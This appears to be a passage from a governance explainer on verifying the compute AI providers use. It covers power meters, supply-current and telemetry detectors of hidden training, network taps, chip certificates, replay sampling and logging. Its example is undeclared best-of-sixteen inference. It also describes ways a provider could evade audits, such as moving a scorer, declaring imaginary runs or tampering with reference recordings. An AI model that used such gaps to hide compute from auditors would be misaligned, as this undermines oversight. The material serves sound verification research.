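*E* = *aD* + *bX* + *E*₀

*D* is the number of declared operations and *X* the number of undeclared ones. Each declared operation uses energy *a*, each undeclared one uses *b*, and *E*₀ is the energy used for everything else, such as cooling. The meter measures only the total energy, *E*. Even if the auditor knows *D*, many values of *X* fit the reading, because *a*, *b* and *E*₀ can all vary.

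Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the machine's full-speed capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because undeclared work might use a faster format. Extra restrictions, such as letting the auditor re-run the declared work under the conditions observed, lowered the figure to 5.9% in the most restricted case.

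At full speed, the 10,000 chips in the example could do 2.6e25 FLOP in a month, so the remainder of 9.4e24 is about 36% of their capacity. If the A100 results carried over, a power meter alone might not reveal it. A meter combined with all the restrictions would reveal it, but could still miss up to 1.5e24 FLOP a month.

The third approach is to check whether the chips' electrical behaviour matches the declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with a current probe on a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson recorded the current while the chip was idle and while it ran a small language model, then fitted a detector to flag anything that looked different. The detector needed no examples of training. It caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had mixed into the declared work, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm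 in 8.8 hours.

If the recordings of permitted work are incomplete or someone has tampered with them, the detector can miss training without any sign of failure. Kimpson's model also had only 168 million parameters, so the results may not carry over directly to large models spread over many chips.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would probably classify discarded candidates as ordinary inference. If the provider declared "answering customers", the pattern would fit all 7.2 million chip-hours, including those used for the 23.6 billion discarded candidates, and the auditor would find no unexplained chip use.

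### Telling training from inference

Auditors could also use readings that the chips already provide. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. They did this for 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, covering training, inference and other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

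Accuracy was lower when the work was disguised. The method also requires readings that the operator can't alter, and if the operator owns the chips, that would take special protections in the hardware. False alarms could also be a problem at scale. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training, so if 10,000 chips were only answering customers, it might flag around 300 of them at any moment. An auditor could raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

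A classifier could still narrow down the explanations for a remainder. If it showed convincingly that the chips did no training, the missing 9.4e24 FLOP must have gone to other work. The chips might have produced the discarded candidates, run the provider's own research agents, or generated synthetic data. The EU would still count generating synthetic data as training compute.

### What crosses the network

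Network taps copy the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues consider taps between individual chips the most informative, but installing them would require changes to proprietary hardware that is often packaged together with the chips. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would capture less. Either kind of tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to keep random samples or process the data immediately.

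Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, instead propose taps where the data centre connects to the outside world. The system would work in three steps:

1. A device on every connection hashes the contents of all messages entering and leaving, and sends the hashes to the auditor.
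2. The operator keeps the original data.
3. The auditor later picks some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks that it produces the same hashes.

The auditor never reads the data. The operator receives an optical copy of everything the device sends to the auditor and can use it to confirm that the device sends only hashes. The design has not been built yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

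In the sixteen-candidate example, one prompt enters the data centre and one answer leaves. The other fifteen candidates never reach the tap, so they have no hashes. Cankaya and colleagues argue that once the auditor has verified enough work, the operator would have had no time or spare capacity for hidden work. This argument holds only if the verified work fills the cluster. Here the returned answers account for about 9% of the capacity used, so even an honest provider would have to declare its discarded candidates to pass.

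A related design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts taps around smaller groups of machines. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, suggests groups of a few hundred chips for inference. The operator would also write a manifest listing which hashes belong to which job.

Tapping smaller groups of machines could reveal some discarded candidates. All sixteen candidates cross a tap if the scorer runs outside the group, but only the winner does if it runs inside. A provider could therefore change what the taps record by moving its scorer, perhaps for ordinary engineering reasons. The part of the draft that would reveal chip use unaccounted for by declared work is a check of that work against the chips' processing and memory capacity, but Cankaya only sketches it and refers to research that others have not yet published.

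### Records made by the chips

A chip could keep its own record of what it runs. Many chips already have secure boot, a feature meant to let them start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues suggest that this software could sign a certificate for every run, stating which model and data the chip used. They outline a way to prevent the operator from deleting a certificate or running the chip without creating one.

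For the example request, the certificates would cover all sixteen candidates, whether or not the provider wanted to declare them, but would not show what happened to each one afterwards. An auditor could identify the candidates that left the data centre by comparing the certificates with the hashes from the taps. The rest would have been either discarded or stored, and the provider would have to say which.

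Open-source software already offers a limited version of such certificates. Security is the main obstacle to relying on them. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind, and Baker and colleagues doubted that the next generation of AI chips would be robust enough. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

### Re-running the returned answer

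An auditor can check declared work by re-execution, which means running a random sample of logged jobs again. To make exactly the same text reproducible, the operator must record the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices, and anything that affects rounding. Chips round numbers as they add them, so a different order of addition can change the result. Cankaya lists five things that affect rounding: the type of hardware, the exact model, how the model is split among the chips, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of sequences the chips process together. Only the batch size changes while a model is in service. Cankaya has reproduced a chip's rounding in software for Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

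The auditor needs surprisingly few checks. If a share *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching a provider that falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there are. For the example request, re-running 3,000 single answers would take about 1.8e18 FLOP, or a little over one chip-hour.

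Suppose the provider's log contains only the 1.57 billion returned answers. All 3,000 checks succeed, and the auditor correctly concludes that very few of the records are false. But the checks don't detect that 91% of the computing is missing from the log, because they cover only logged work.

Re-running an answer shows that the declared model could produce it from the declared prompt. It doesn't show how many other answers the model wrote, because the candidates are independent of one another. If a provider generates sixteen candidates and returns one, the returned text is the same as if the provider had never generated the other fifteen.

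The batch size is a partial exception because it affects rounding. An exact replay might show that the chips processed the returned answer together with 63 other sequences, but these might include the discarded candidates or all belong to other customers. If the provider stored whole batches for the auditor to replay, the log would also contain any discarded candidates from the same batch, but not those generated on other chips. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has released code that gives the same result whatever the batch size, which makes replay easier but removes the evidence of what ran alongside an answer.

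A rule that fixed every seed in advance, based on the request and candidate numbers, could provide stronger evidence. A provider that claimed to generate only one candidate could then return only the text that candidate 1's seed produces. If it had secretly chosen the best of sixteen, candidate 1 would win only about once in sixteen requests, and replays of the other requests would fail. Baker and colleagues mention tying seeds to a value supplied by the auditor, though their purpose is to prove when an output was generated. The rule would work only if the provider couldn't vary the prompt or other settings instead, and it would not reveal candidates generated for a different purpose.

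An operator could also declare a job more times than it ran it and use the imaginary runs to hide other work. Baker and colleagues suggest that auditors search for nearly identical entries and require them to be rare, since an efficient operator would normally store a result and reuse it. But an honest log of a best-of-*N* job with sixteen candidates contains sixteen entries with the same prompt and model, which look like duplicates. The auditor would have to compare the seeds and outputs as well, and check that replaying each entry reproduces its recorded output.

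### The log that would settle it

When an auditor asks about the missing 9.4e24 FLOP, the provider may answer that the chips were generating candidates it later discarded. This may be true, but the auditor can't verify it without records. Examples produced on request would prove nothing, because the provider could generate 3,000 new candidates in about an hour on one chip.

The provider has to commit to its records as it creates them, before it knows which ones the auditor will choose. It can do this by sending the auditor a hash of each record. To fake 23.6 billion discarded candidates that would pass random checks, it would then have to generate nearly all of them, which would take about as much computing as the fakes were meant to account for.

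The log described earlier for token-bill audits already covers the model, the scorer and the number of candidates, with their lengths and outcomes. To let an auditor match that log against the chips and replay its entries, the provider would need to add at least these details for every candidate:

- the purpose, recorded before generation starts: a customer's request, training data, evaluation or research
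- the chips used, and the start and finish times
- the seed and batch sizes needed for a replay
- hashes of the prompt and the output

The log also needs separate times for runs of the scorer. Recorded times let the auditor compare the log with the power meter hour by hour. A gap on one group of chips on one night is easier to investigate than a gap in a monthly total. Each job's purpose also matters, because the EU counts compute spent on discarded samples of training data but not on failed experiments, though an auditor could not confirm the purpose by re-running the job.

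Storing all this is cheap. At 200 bytes per entry, the 25 billion candidates in the example need about 5 terabytes. The text needs another 207 terabytes at 4 bytes per token, and recording a two-byte batch size for every token written adds 100 terabytes. The total of roughly 310 terabytes fits on 12 large disks. These would cost about €6,000 at the price Cankaya and colleagues give, while renting the chips for the month would cost $14.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, a rate Baker and colleagues use. A real system would also need backups, but storage would still be a tiny part of the cost.

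Cankaya and colleagues estimate a much larger figure for their own system, 1,260 petabytes a year for a data centre with 100,000 chips. They assume the worst case, in which every token leaves in a separate message with about 200 bytes of packaging. Even so, they estimate that the disks would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

Confidentiality is the harder problem. Prompts can contain medical records or state secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep any data. A full log would also preserve thousands of words per request that the customer never saw. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the text for only a few days, storing it in the customer's own country, letting large customers hold their own records, or exempting small ones.

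They also suggest keeping only a random sample, which the auditor would choose from the hashes. If the auditor chose one candidate in a million, the provider would have to keep about 25,000 candidates from the month, or roughly 200 megabytes of output. If all of them replayed correctly, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.012% of the entries were false. The provider could delete the text of the other candidates and keep only the numbers and hashes.

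Candidate counts are also commercially sensitive. In Cankaya's design, the detailed records stay inside the provider's data centre, where computers trusted by each side check them independently. By default the auditor receives only the result of the check and, if something is wrong, the hashes of the suspicious data.

Until such logs exist, an auditor may learn more from a company's staff than from sensors. An engineer who maintains the service would normally know whether it generates one candidate per request or sixteen. Baker and colleagues consider staff interviews and whistleblower programmes the methods closest to ready, but they are unsure how well these would work if the company's staff were loyal or knew little about one another's projects.
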